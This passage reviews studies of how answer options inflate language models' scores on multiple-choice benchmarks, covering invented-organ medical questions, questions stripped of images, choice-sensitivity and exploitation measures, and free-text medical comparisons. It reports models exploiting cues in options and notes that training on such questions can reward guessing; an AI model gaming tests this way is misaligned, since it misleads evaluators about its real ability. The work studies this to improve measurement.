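Unlike tests that hide the stem, *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) keeps the question and removes the model's knowledge of the subject. A physician made up an organ called the Glianorex, with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the physician's notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote questions from it in the style of the US licensing exam. This produced 488 questions in English, which the models also translated into French.

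The models tested, mostly from 2023 and 2024, averaged 63.8%, although none had read the textbooks. Two physicians each answered a sample of 100 questions, and both scored 27%, about what blind guessing would give. They said they mostly had to guess because the questions relied on made-up terms.

Griot and colleagues then removed the stems as well. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% on the options alone, so it kept nearly half of its margin over chance. The rest of the margin depended on the stem, even though the stem described a gland that doesn't exist. The model probably gained part of this by analogy with real medicine, since its written explanations applied general facts about autoimmune disease to the invented diseases. The options it chose were not significantly longer or shorter than the others.

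Language models wrote every question, and machine-written options give more clues to the answer than most, so the 64% doesn't show that a model could score as high on a real medical exam through test-taking skill. Using two models to write the questions guards against the quirks of either one, but not against habits they share with the models that took the test. GPT-4 Turbo both wrote questions and took the test. The physicians had no such advantage, so the gap between 64% and 27% probably exaggerates how much better models are than physicians at taking tests in general.

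Models that did well on MedQA also tended to do well on the Glianorex questions, with MedQA scores accounting for about 60% of the variation in the English results. Griot and colleagues suggest that rising medical scores may partly reflect better pattern recognition, although more capable models should do better on both tests anyway. In the same study, two medical versions of Mistral-7B, both trained partly or wholly on multiple-choice questions, beat the original model on the English questions but not on the French ones. Their training can't have taught them anything about an imaginary gland, so they must have gained something else, such as familiarity with the format or with medical English.

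### Diagnostic questions without their images

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from questions published by the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question includes a short description of a patient and one or more images, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions.

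A model can legitimately score well without the image if the description is enough for a diagnosis. The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Many stems contained little more than "What is the diagnosis?" With five options, chance accuracy was 20%.

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
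| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the better response when a scan is missing, though it would get the lowest score on a benchmark.

Gu and colleagues then replaced the distractors with options from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell as they replaced more of them, reaching 20.0% when all four were new. GPT-5 seems to have needed the original set of options, because if it had simply favoured common diagnoses, it should still have picked some of the keys among unrelated options. Either the examiner's choice of distractors pointed to the key, or GPT-5 had seen the question before, which is possible because the journals' questions are available online. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. With the image present, the same replacements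 raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%, as one would expect if irrelevant distractors are easy to eliminate.

### Whether models use the options when they have the question

None of these experiments shows how a model answers when it has the complete question. A model that sees only the options must rely on cues in them, but it might ignore those cues when it also sees the question. Similarly, a student who could guess the correct option from its wording may still work out the answer, and would get the same mark either way. High options-only accuracy therefore shows that a benchmark could reward shortcuts, but finding out whether models take them requires a different kind of experiment.

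In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a contrast set, a collection of questions chosen to reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut. It contained 820 questions from six commonsense datasets with high options-only accuracy. None of the 12 models they tested appeared to depend on options-only shortcuts when also given the question. They concluded that such shortcuts are not the sole reason for high leaderboard positions. This is the best direct evidence for the objection, but it covers only commonsense questions and models available in 2024. It also doesn't rule out that the options help in ways that involve the question, such as elimination.

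TruthfulQA's creators offered a similar defence of its old scores. Models ranked much the same on the old and new versions, and nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with the original five or six. The creators argued that if models had been exploiting the extra options, they would have scored higher with more of them. The similar ranking is reasonable evidence for this defence, but the higher scores are weak evidence because random guessing would also score higher, rising from under 20% to 50%.

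Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder Than Questions*, tried to separate the influence of the question from that of the options within a single answer. Their method uses the log-probability that a model assigns to each option. They first calculate this score with the question left blank, which gives the part due to the options. The change in the score when the question is included is the part due to the question. They then compare how much each part contributes to the top-scoring option's lead over the second. If the part due to the options contributes more, they call the decision choice-sensitive.

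Suppose a model scores vasopressin 2 units above aldosterone when it is given only the options, and 3 units above when the question about lithium is included. The options account for 2 of the 3 units and the question for 1, so the decision is choice-sensitive.

Across models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, about 20% to 40% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt listed the options, and 50% to 60% under cloze scoring. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, scored by letter, the breakdown was:

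| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Question contributed more | 53.8% | 22.6% |
| Options contributed more | 14.1% | 9.6% |

The model's total score was therefore about 68%, and roughly a fifth of its correct answers depended more on the options than on the question. Those 14 points are better read as a rough upper limit on the correct answers that came mainly from a preference among the options, because the model might have got some of them right without that preference. In the lithium example, the question also favours vasopressin, so the model might well have chosen it anyway. The figure excludes any help from elimination, because a model that uses the question to reject distractors would count as relying on the question.

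Cho and colleagues also propose a score that removes the prior preference. For an option *x*, a question *Q* and a set of options *C*, it is

(log P(*x* | *Q*, *C*) − log P(*x* | *C*)) / (−log P(*x* | *C*))

The score is 0 if the question makes no difference to the option's probability and 1 if the question makes the option certain. In one test, "Hello, everyone." replaced one distractor in each HellaSwag item. Llama 3.1 8B chose this greeting 93.2% of the time under ordinary cloze scoring, because it is a common phrase, but almost never under the new score. The new score helped less when the options were lettered. When one distractor on MMLU was an instruction to ignore the other options, the model chose it 27.5% of the time under the usual method and 10.1% under the new one.

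The new score lowered accuracy slightly when the prompt listed the options, which suggests that prior preferences had been helping a little. The models were small and medium-sized and chose an answer without writing out their reasoning, so the estimate may not hold for reasoning models, which Raman and colleagues found to be especially good at exploiting the options.

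## Experiments that ask the same question with and without options

Raman and colleagues gave 27 models the same questions with and without answer options to measure how much the options help. The models ranged from Mixtral 8x7B, released in 2023, to OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, and 11 of them were reasoning models. The 15 benchmarks included MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA and GPQA Diamond, along with sets of mathematics, programming and economics problems.

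### Options before, after or never

A model that sees the options at the start can use them throughout its working. Raman and colleagues therefore varied when the options appeared.

| What the model receives | When it reasons |
|---|---|
| Options only | With the options in view |
| Question and options together | With the options in view |
| Question only | Without ever seeing options |
| Question, then options | Before the options appear, after which it must give a single letter |
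| Question, then options | Before the options appear and again afterwards |

The second row is ordinary multiple choice and the third is free text. Reasoning models cannot answer without first working through the problem, so they were tested on the fifth version instead of the fourth.

Before testing free text, the researchers removed questions whose stems referred to the options, such as "Which of the following", or were unfinished sentences. This left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, and about 63% of a suite that included ARC and MedMCQA. A program graded the free-text answers by comparing numbers or testing whether two expressions were algebraically equal. If the program could not handle a question's stored answer, the question was left out of the free-text comparison. The main results therefore lean towards questions with numbers, formulas or other very short answers.

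### The exploitation measure

Some of the format gap is just lucky guessing. To remove that part, Raman and colleagues define exploitation, *E*, for a model that scores *A*_MC with *k* options and *A*_FT in free text:

*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT(*k* − 1)/*k*

*E* is the model's multiple-choice score minus the score it would get by guessing blindly on every question it missed in free text.

The model in the earlier example scores 62.5% with four options and 40% in free text. Blind guessing on the 60% of questions it can't answer in free text would raise its score to 55%, so *E* is 0.075, or 7.5 points. These points come from the questions on which the model could rule out two distractors. The classical correction for guessing put the same benefit at 10 points because it rescales scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100.

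*E* has an upper limit of (1 − *A*_FT)(*k* − 1)/*k*, so a model that does very well in free text can't have a high *E*, however skilled it is at using options. *E* also depends on accurate grading. A model that knew half the answers and guessed blindly on the rest would score 62.5% in multiple choice too. If a grader wrongly rejected a fifth of its correct free-text answers, its free-text score would be 40% and *E* would again be 0.075, although the model had not exploited the options.

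### How much the options helped

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the difference was even larger for reasoning models. Nearly every model also did better with options than expected from its free-text score plus blind guessing. The strongest model, o3, scored 77.3% in free text, so seeing the options could add at most 22.7 points.

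Reasoning models generally had higher values of *E*, but the larger ones did not exploit the options more than the smaller ones. The three highest values came from models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. Raman and colleagues attribute this partly to a ceiling effect, since nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. Any extra ability in the larger models therefore mainly raised their free-text scores, which narrowed the gap between the two formats.

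Reasoning models were also better at answering from the options alone, and even the weakest of them beat the best non-reasoning model. But the best result, from Qwen3 32B, was only 13 points above chance, much less than the gaps between the two formats. Most of the benefit of having options must therefore come from using them together with the question.

Training may help explain why reasoning models gain more. Developers often train them by rewarding answers that a program can check, and multiple-choice questions are a convenient source. Guo, Ge and colleagues, in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, warn that training on these questions can reward random guessing and simple elimination. Nobody has shown that such training caused the differences Raman and colleagues measured.

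### When the options appear only after reasoning

Multiple choice was a good proxy for free-text performance when models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. To test whether models gained from reasoning with the options in view, Raman and colleagues subtracted the score each model could get from the options alone. They also favoured the version with delayed options by counting a question as correct if either the free-text answer or the letter chosen afterwards was right. All but one of the models tested this way still did better when they could see the options while reasoning. The Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched off for the second step, had a larger advantage than any non-reasoning model.

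Delaying the options had a different effect when models could reason again after the options appeared. With the same generous scoring, reasoning models did better under this arrangement than in ordinary multiple choice.

In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) found a similar pattern with video questions. They tested three AI agents that search a video step by step before answering, and showed them the options at the start, halfway through or only at the final step. Across six benchmarks, every agent scored within 3.4 points of its ordinary multiple-choice score when it saw the options only at the final step. The options therefore did little to guide the search, and most of their benefit came when the agent chose its answer.

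At that final step, an agent could still compare the options with everything it had found. Piercy and colleagues also had a separate model match each agent's free-text answer to the closest option, which usually gave lower scores. On LVBench, a test of long videos, an agent called Gaia scored 82.3% with options from the start, 79.2% with options at the end, and 67.8% when its free-text answers were matched to the options. Gaia could often choose the correct option even when its free-text answer was too unclear for the matching model to identify it.

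### What models did with the options

A model might calculate 41.7 and, if the options include 42 but not 41.7, choose 42 because it is the closest. This accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. The share was much higher for some small non-reasoning models, reaching 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

Chandak and colleagues describe another way in which a list of options can help a model. The models they tested usually began by solving the question as if it had no options. If their answer was missing from the list, they tried again or checked each option in turn. A missing answer is therefore a sign of a mistake, and free-text questions provide no such sign. However, Raman and colleagues found that when a model chose a wrong option, that option was often misleading about the mistake the model had actually made.

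To test what models do when the correct answer is missing, Raman and colleagues replaced it with "No other option is correct" in a quarter of the four-option questions. In the rest, this statement replaced a distractor. When models saw only the options, the change cut the lead of reasoning models over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models chose the new option 55.8% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time, and in their working they often treated the task as a trick question.

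Reasoning models also scored 2 to 15 points lower than on ordinary multiple choice when they worked on the question first and then saw a list that included "none of the above". When the correct answer was missing, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose "none of the above" 58% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. When the correct answer was listed, it rejected every listed answer on only 6% of questions. Raman and colleagues report a similar pattern for most reasoning models, but QwQ 32B was far less reliable and was right only 21% of the time when it chose "none of the above".

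Harder distractors did not reliably solve this problem. After correction for guessing, most models still gained from the options alone on MMLU-Pro, though less than on MMLU. Reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models gained from MMLU's. The two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro, as did the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options.

### Could strict grading explain the gap?

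Raman and colleagues' program accepts a number only if it equals the stored answer after rounding. The code printed in their paper treats a whole number such as 12 as 12.0, so it would reject 12 when the stored answer is 12.3. It also can't match "ADH" with "vasopressin", two names for the same hormone. Errors like these would lower free-text scores and increase the measured gap.

Wrongly rejected answers would have to be very common, however, to explain the whole gap between the two scores. Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 55% in free text. If the options helped only through lucky guesses, the model knew about 87% of the answers, and the grader must have rejected more than a third of its correct free-text answers. A grader is unlikely to make that many mistakes with numerical answers, though it could with answers in ordinary language.

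Mathematics provides a fairer test because software can reliably check whether two expressions are equal. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, the hardest problems from the MATH set of competition questions, with and without options. Agreement between the two sets of grades, measured by Scott's pi, was only 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the correct option but gave a wrong free-text answer.

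*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* tested the grading explanation on 670 problems in atmospheric science. Models either chose from four options or wrote a program to calculate the answer. The researchers corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing and accepted any calculated answer within 20% of the reference answer.

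| Model | With options, corrected for guessing | Calculated answer, within 20% | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 84.7% | 55.7% | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.1% | 29.6% | 21.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 42.7% | 21.9% | 20.8 |

Rounding errors can't account for differences this large, but mistakes in the answer key explain part of them. The problems came from 67 templates, and an audit found faults in 19. On a faulty problem, a correct calculation earns no credit, but a model can still pick the option marked as right. Removing these problems reduced the difference to between 12 and 27 points. Writing a program was probably not a major obstacle for the stronger models, which did about equally well on a separate set of problems whether they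 answered in code or in prose. For models that program poorly, though, the table may overstate the effect of the options.

Grading matters much more when the answer is a description. On EgoSchema, a video benchmark with five options per question, Piercy and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% with options. Two model graders put its free-text accuracy at 22.6% and 30.2%, a gap of at least 50 points. But when another model matched each free-text answer to the closest option, the score was 73.9%, a gap of only about 7 points. The real gap depends on how complete an answer has to be. The two graders probably rejected some answers for missing details, while matching would accept a vague answer if it was closer to the correct option than to the wrong ones.

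A gap between multiple-choice and free-text scores can also remain after the options are carefully edited. *VIRA-Bench* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tutoring videos, using options of similar length and excluding questions that two models could answer without the video. Two other models, when shown the video, scored about 12 points lower in free text than in multiple choice. Surface patterns can explain little of that drop, because these models scored just under 30% from the question and options alone, where chance was 25%. Grading errors probably explain only part of it, since the text-matching program that graded the answers agreed with human judgments on 96% of a 50-answer sample.

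Models may also decline to answer more often when they have no list to choose from. *CLADE* (2026) showed models a relevant page and then asked them about diseases. When the page named the answer, models abstained on 37.5% to 47.5% of free-text questions and 7.5% to 24.5% of multiple-choice questions. The free-text samples had only 40 questions each, but the results suggest that abstentions can account for some of the difference in scores between formats.

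### Changed rankings and stronger models

Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague to answer without options, so their comparison avoids one of the main objections to free-text tests. Two annotators agreed that 126 questions in GPQA Diamond were specific enough and had a single correct answer. Accuracy on these questions fell by more than 20 percentage points across the 17 models when they answered in free text. The best model available in 2025 scored about 60%.

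The models also ranked differently in free-text testing. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell considerably. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft's WizardLM dropped. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise, which Chandak and colleagues suggest is because these models had been optimised for conversation. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is right, multiple choice may favour models whose developers focused more on benchmark scores.

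*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about rankings and about which models lose the most accuracy without options. The researchers asked six chatbots with web search about that day's BBC reports, both with five options and in free text. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without. Three models graded the free-text answers, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them.

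The gap was 22 points for GPT-4o mini, the weakest chatbot, 13 for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. The ranking was the same in both formats, but a ranking of six models has fewer ways to change than a ranking of 17, and the comparison used questions from only one day. Gemini 3 Pro's figure is less certain than the others because the model answered only 100 of the 150 questions.

This seems to contradict the finding that larger models and reasoning models benefit more from options. Part of the conflict comes from measuring the gap between scores with and without options in percentage points. In the study's main two-week test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.7% with options and GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. If each model matched its own score on the day of the comparison, their free-text scores would have been about 83% and 47%.

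| Model | Missed in free text | Gained with options | Share of missed questions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.3% | 11 points | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.0% | 22 points | 42% |

By this rough calculation, the stronger chatbot gained fewer points but made better use of the options on the questions it would otherwise have missed. Both findings could then be correct, because a better model has fewer wrong answers to fix but may fix a larger share of them when given options. The gap between scores with and without options could be small for a weak model that can't use the options, larger for a model that can, and small again for one that answers most questions correctly without them.

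Differences in grading probably widen the difference between the studies. Raman and colleagues graded by fixed rules, while the news study's judges accepted different wordings with the same meaning. The subjects also suit different methods. A model can test each option in an equation to see which one works, but it can't use calculation to check where peace talks took place. A chatbot that finds the right news report can usually give the answer in either format.

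The answer options in the news questions still helped, even though the distractors were meant to prevent elimination. With web search off, chatbots scored 51% to 61% on multiple-choice questions about events after their training, where chance was 20%. In the atmospheric-science results, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in both formats, but the gap between its two scores was about 10 points larger than Qwen-2.5-72B's, so a strong model does not necessarily have a small gap.

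### When multiple choice understates ability

Multiple-choice scores can also be too low, most simply when a program misreads a model's answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) studied eight small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the models explained their reasoning, a program that searched for standard answer phrases found no answer in 8.2% of responses to a corrected version of MMLU. For science and mathematics questions, the figure was 11.3%. Using a language model trained to extract answers instead raised the average score from 57.6% to 60.3%.

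Requiring models to answer in a fixed format instead of reasoning freely made their responses easier to read, but it lowered accuracy on science and mathematics from 47.2% to 43.6% with the same extraction model. Some responses had no clear answer for a program to extract. One response correctly stated in its reasoning that most Venus figurines come from Europe, but its final line was "B. Africa".

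A badly designed scoring program can distort results far more. Piercy and colleagues found that the official program for one video benchmark scored a model at 17.3%, while a more flexible program scored the same responses at 50.8%. The official program did not accept answer letters in parentheses, the format the model used in 562 of 868 responses.

Models can also answer correctly in free text but then choose the wrong option when they have to reply with a single letter. Raman and colleagues found that the rate of this error ranged from under 1% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. Such a wide range suggests that some models had trouble with the instruction or the lettering, so their scores when options appeared late would have understated what they had worked out. The researchers therefore also gave credit for the free-text answer when they compared the two arrangements.

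Distractors can mislead models as well as people. When Raman and colleagues showed models only the options, some non-reasoning models scored below chance because features of the options steered them towards wrong answers. This usually happened on benchmarks that began as free-text tests and had distractors added later.

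## The same comparison in medicine and biology

On medical exam questions, the measured gap between large models' multiple-choice and free-text scores ranges from about 4 to 39 points. Differences between the models explain some of that range, since the smallest gaps come from the newest models. Much of the rest probably depends on which questions the researchers kept after removing the options and how strictly they graded the written answers.

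### FreeMedQA

FreeMedQA is a set of medical questions that each come in a multiple-choice and a free-text version. In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) used it to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, with a language model grading the free-text answers. On average, the models scored 39.43 percentage points lower in free text than in multiple choice, while people scored 22.29 points lower. *Scientific Reports* published the study in November 2025 as *The pitfalls of multiple-choice questions in generative AI and medical education*.

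The researchers also hid the question a piece at a time. When the models saw only the options, the three averaged 6.70 points above chance, and GPT-4o scored 37.34%. Free-text accuracy was close to zero because there was no question to answer. Surface patterns that work without the question can therefore explain only a small part of the 39-point drop.

Blind guessing explains more of the gap between multiple-choice and free-text scores. With four options, it adds at most 25 points, and only for a model that could write none of the answers. At least 14 points would still come from recognition, elimination or questions that no longer had one clear answer once the options were removed.

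Ambiguity could explain much of the 39-point gap. Physicians rejected 29 of the 100 US licensing questions as too ambiguous to score without options. If the same share of FreeMedQA became unanswerable, and models lost all of those questions, ambiguity would account for 29 of the 39 points. But that is an extreme case, because a loosely worded question often still leads to the expected answer.

Ambiguous questions should cause trouble for people too, and the human scores fell by 22 points in total, including the loss of any help people had been getting from the options. Ambiguity therefore probably explains well under 22 points of the models' drop, leaving at least about 17 points that need another explanation. This comparison is rough, because a group that starts with a lower score has fewer points to lose, and medical students may be better than models at guessing what an examiner wants.

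### Diagnosis and treatment questions

In June 2023, Casals-Farre, Baskaran and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 191 questions from the official mock papers for the UK's medical licensing exam, with and without their five options (*Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)*, 2025). It answered 168 correctly with the options (88%) and 130 without them (68%).

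The researchers classed a free-text response as "indeterminate" if it contained the right answer among several alternatives. Without options, GPT-4 answered 84.2% of diagnosis questions correctly, and 7.0% of its responses were indeterminate. It answered only 51.2% of questions about managing a patient's condition correctly, but most of the other responses were indeterminate (32.6%) rather than wrong (16.2%). Questions about drugs had the highest share of indeterminate responses, at 34.4%.

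A patient usually has one main diagnosis, but doctors can often choose among several reasonable treatments. Without the answer options, a question no longer shows which treatments the examiner was comparing, so listing several is a sensible response. A list also avoids committing to one answer, so examiners who ask for the single best treatment have grounds to reject it. The gap between multiple-choice and free-text scores on management questions therefore reflects both sensible lists and failures to commit. On diagnosis questions the gap was only 7 points, or about four questions, so GPT-4 had little trouble producing a diagnosis without answer options.

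GPT-4 got eight questions right in free text but wrong when given the options. The net difference was 38 questions, so it got about 46 right only with the options.

### Removing the options and adding a conversation

Exam questions also give a doctor all the relevant facts in one paragraph, called a vignette. CRAFT-MD, a test described in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), removes this help. The tested model interviews a simulated patient, played by a second model that has the vignette and answers in everyday language. After the interview, the tested model either gives a diagnosis in free text or chooses from four options it has not seen before.

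The researchers used 2,000 cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA, and ran each conversation five times. They also gave the models the original vignettes in both formats, so the effect of the options can be separated from the effect of the conversation. The GPT models were November 2023 versions.

| Model | Vignette, with options | Vignette, free text | Conversation, with options | Conversation, free text |
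|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 37.5% | 46.7% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 7B (v2) | 63.7% | 22.2% | 42.6% | 6.6% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 39.5% | 16.9% | 31.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82% on ordinary exam questions to 26% in free-text conversation. Removing the answer options lowered its accuracy by 33 points with a vignette and by 36 after a conversation. Replacing the vignette with a conversation lowered it by 19 points with options and by 22 without. For all four models, removing the options had a larger effect than switching to a conversation, and for GPT-4 the combined drop was roughly the sum of the two separate drops.

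Lucky guesses made up a much larger share of LLaMA-2's gap than of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 had guessed blindly on every vignette it missed in free text, it would have gained about 13 points, leaving 21 of its 33-point gap, which Raman and colleagues call exploitation. LLaMA-2 would have gained 21 points by guessing, out of a gap of 23, so it hardly used the options even though it scored much lower in free text.

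The conversation made diagnosis harder mainly because the models didn't collect all the facts. To test this, Johri and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite what the patient had disclosed as a single paragraph. With answer options, GPT-4 scored 66.9% on these summaries, recovering only about 4 of the 19 points it had lost in conversation. In free text, the summaries made no significant difference. Dermatologists who read a sample of the conversations judged that GPT-4 had taken a complete history in 71% of its interviews, and Mistral in 9%.

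In nearly half of GPT-4's interviews, the patient had not revealed enough for the dermatologists to settle on a single most likely diagnosis. With so little information, a model can still narrow down four options, but it has little chance of naming the right disease without them. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the experiment with questions from neurosurgery board exams and also found lower accuracy in conversation.

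### How much of the CRAFT-MD gap is ambiguity or grading?

The dermatology results provide some evidence that few of the cases were too ambiguous to answer without options. One dermatologist scored 86% with options, and another scored 87% in free text. Nobody could have scored 87% if a large share of the cases had been unanswerable without options. The comparison between formats is weak, though, because the second dermatologist may simply have been better.

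The dermatologists also said they were unsure about many cases from public sources because they would have needed a photograph to make a firm diagnosis. Another dermatologist identified cases with more than one possible diagnosis, and the models' free-text scores rose when the researchers left those cases out. Ambiguity therefore explains part of the gap, though the experts' scores suggest it is a minor part for skin diseases. Nobody ran the same check on the other 11 specialties.

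Grading errors are also too rare to explain the gap. GPT-4 graded the free-text diagnoses and agreed with medical experts 93.35% of the time on the skin cases. Even if GPT-4 had wrongly rejected a correct answer in every disagreement, correcting those grades would raise the average free-text score by less than 7 points.

Some of the scoring rules were strict, however. A response that named more than one diagnosis scored zero, so GPT-4's "indeterminate" answers in the UK study would have failed here. The grader accepted "lymphoma" when the reference answer was "Hodgkin's lymphoma", but rejected "Hodgkin's lymphoma" when the reference answer was "lymphoma". Johri and colleagues reasoned that the vignette might not justify the more specific diagnosis, and they acknowledged that this rule could understate the models' accuracy.

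The prompts may also have differed in the specialty they named. The free-text prompt printed in the paper describes the model as specialising in dermatology, while the multiple-choice prompt has a blank for the specialty. If the researchers used the dermatology wording for all 12 specialties, it could have lowered free-text scores on cases outside dermatology.

### When the two formats use different questions

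Some medical benchmarks contain both formats but ask different questions in each. *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2026) has 32,603 questions from French medical exams: 17,017 have one correct option out of five, 10,617 have several correct options, and 4,969 ask for a short written answer. Free text usually seems easier, judging by the scores of six of the 14 models tested.

| Model | One correct option (accuracy) | Free text (score out of 100) |
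|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.2% | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.0% | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.9% | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 47.3 |

The difference between these two columns doesn't measure the format gap, because the multiple-choice test set is unusually hard. Bazoge removed every multiple-choice question that any of three small models had answered correctly, which left 4,343 of the 17,017 single-answer questions. The free-text questions were not filtered this way.

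The filter also helps explain why most of the small models scored below chance. For example, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 13%, while random guessing scored 19%. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B was one of the three models used for filtering, so the test set contained only questions it had already got wrong. Several small reasoning models also ran out of tokens before they reached an answer.

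The scales differ as well. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, but a model judge gave each free-text answer 1 to 10 points, and Bazoge converted the average to a score out of 100. A half-right answer could earn 50, so o3's score of 82 does not mean it answered 82% of the questions correctly. Even a program that only copied the opening words of each question scored 10.

Comparisons within one column are safer. DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o in multiple choice but 17 points lower in free text. This could reflect a real difference in how well the two models write medical answers, or a bias in the judge toward GPT-4o's style. Bazoge also noticed that smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output often turned a free-text question back into multiple choice. They made up options in their reasoning, chose one and sometimes gave only its letter, which made it hard to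 extract an answer to grade.

Which format looks easier can even depend on the choice of scale. In *AI in respiratory care*, Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots the same 90 questions once a day for a week in December 2025. The questions covered international guidelines for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Thirty were yes-or-no questions, 30 had four options and 30 required a written explanation.

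The chatbots got 92.1% of the multiple-choice questions right. In free text, 83.2% of their answers followed the guidelines fully. The researchers gave 0.7 of a mark to answers that left out secondary details and 0.3 to answers that contradicted the guidelines or missed the main recommendation. With this partial credit, the average free-text score works out to 94.4%. Free text therefore looks about 9 points harder than multiple choice if only full marks count, but about 2 points easier with partial credit.

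The rankings partly reversed between formats. Gemini 3 scored lowest in multiple choice (87.6%) and highest in free text (96.5%), while Kimi K1.5 came first in multiple choice and fifth in free text. But Kimi led Gemini in multiple choice by 18 responses out of 210, equivalent to fewer than three questions because each question appeared seven times. Gemini's lead in fully correct written answers was also 18 responses.

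*Medmarks* found the opposite pattern for a Gemini 3 model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first of 61 models on tasks that a program can check, many of them multiple-choice, but eighth of the 12 models tested on open-ended tasks. The open-ended tasks included conversations with patients and required different skills from the exam questions. Neither study asked a Gemini model the same questions in both formats, so neither can show whether a Gemini model is better at choosing an answer or writing one.

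### Laboratory biology

Biology benchmarks are also moving towards written answers. *LAB-Bench* (Laurent, Janizek and colleagues, 2024) introduced more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about research tasks such as reading figures, searching databases and correcting laboratory protocols. Its successor, LABBench2, relies more on written answers.

OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench, as short-answer questions. Each describes a flawed procedure and its result, then asks how to fix the procedure. In its 2025 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, OpenAI said that the short-answer version is harder and more realistic. Scores on that version can show whether a new model is better than the last one, but measuring the gap between formats would also require the same model's score on the original 108 questions.

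*BixBench* (Mitchener, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), a test of biological data analysis, reports both free-text and multiple-choice scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which worked as agents exploring real datasets. The better agent answered 17% of the questions correctly in free text, but neither beat chance on multiple choice. An agent that could answer 17% of the questions and guessed on the rest should have scored well above chance. The options therefore seem not to have helped, and the distractors may have drawn the agents away from correct results.

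The biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, also needed changes because its options contained clues to the correct answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material about dangerous biology from models' training data and wanted to check that the models had not learned it. WMDP is the usual test for this, but a model could use the clues to answer correctly without the knowledge, which would make the removal look less effective than it was.

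The researchers therefore made a version without the questions that models could answer through such shortcuts, nearly a third of the total. They also made a completion version with cloze scoring, which hides the list of options but still doesn't require the model to write its own answer.

### Smaller gaps in newer models

The large drops in FreeMedQA and CRAFT-MD come from models released by 2024. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including four reasoning models from 2025, on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. Its chart includes three of these four, and their drops appear much smaller. GPT-5-mini scored about 91% with options and 86% in free text, Gemini 2.5 Flash about 89% and 85%, and GPT-OSS-120B about 87% and 83%.

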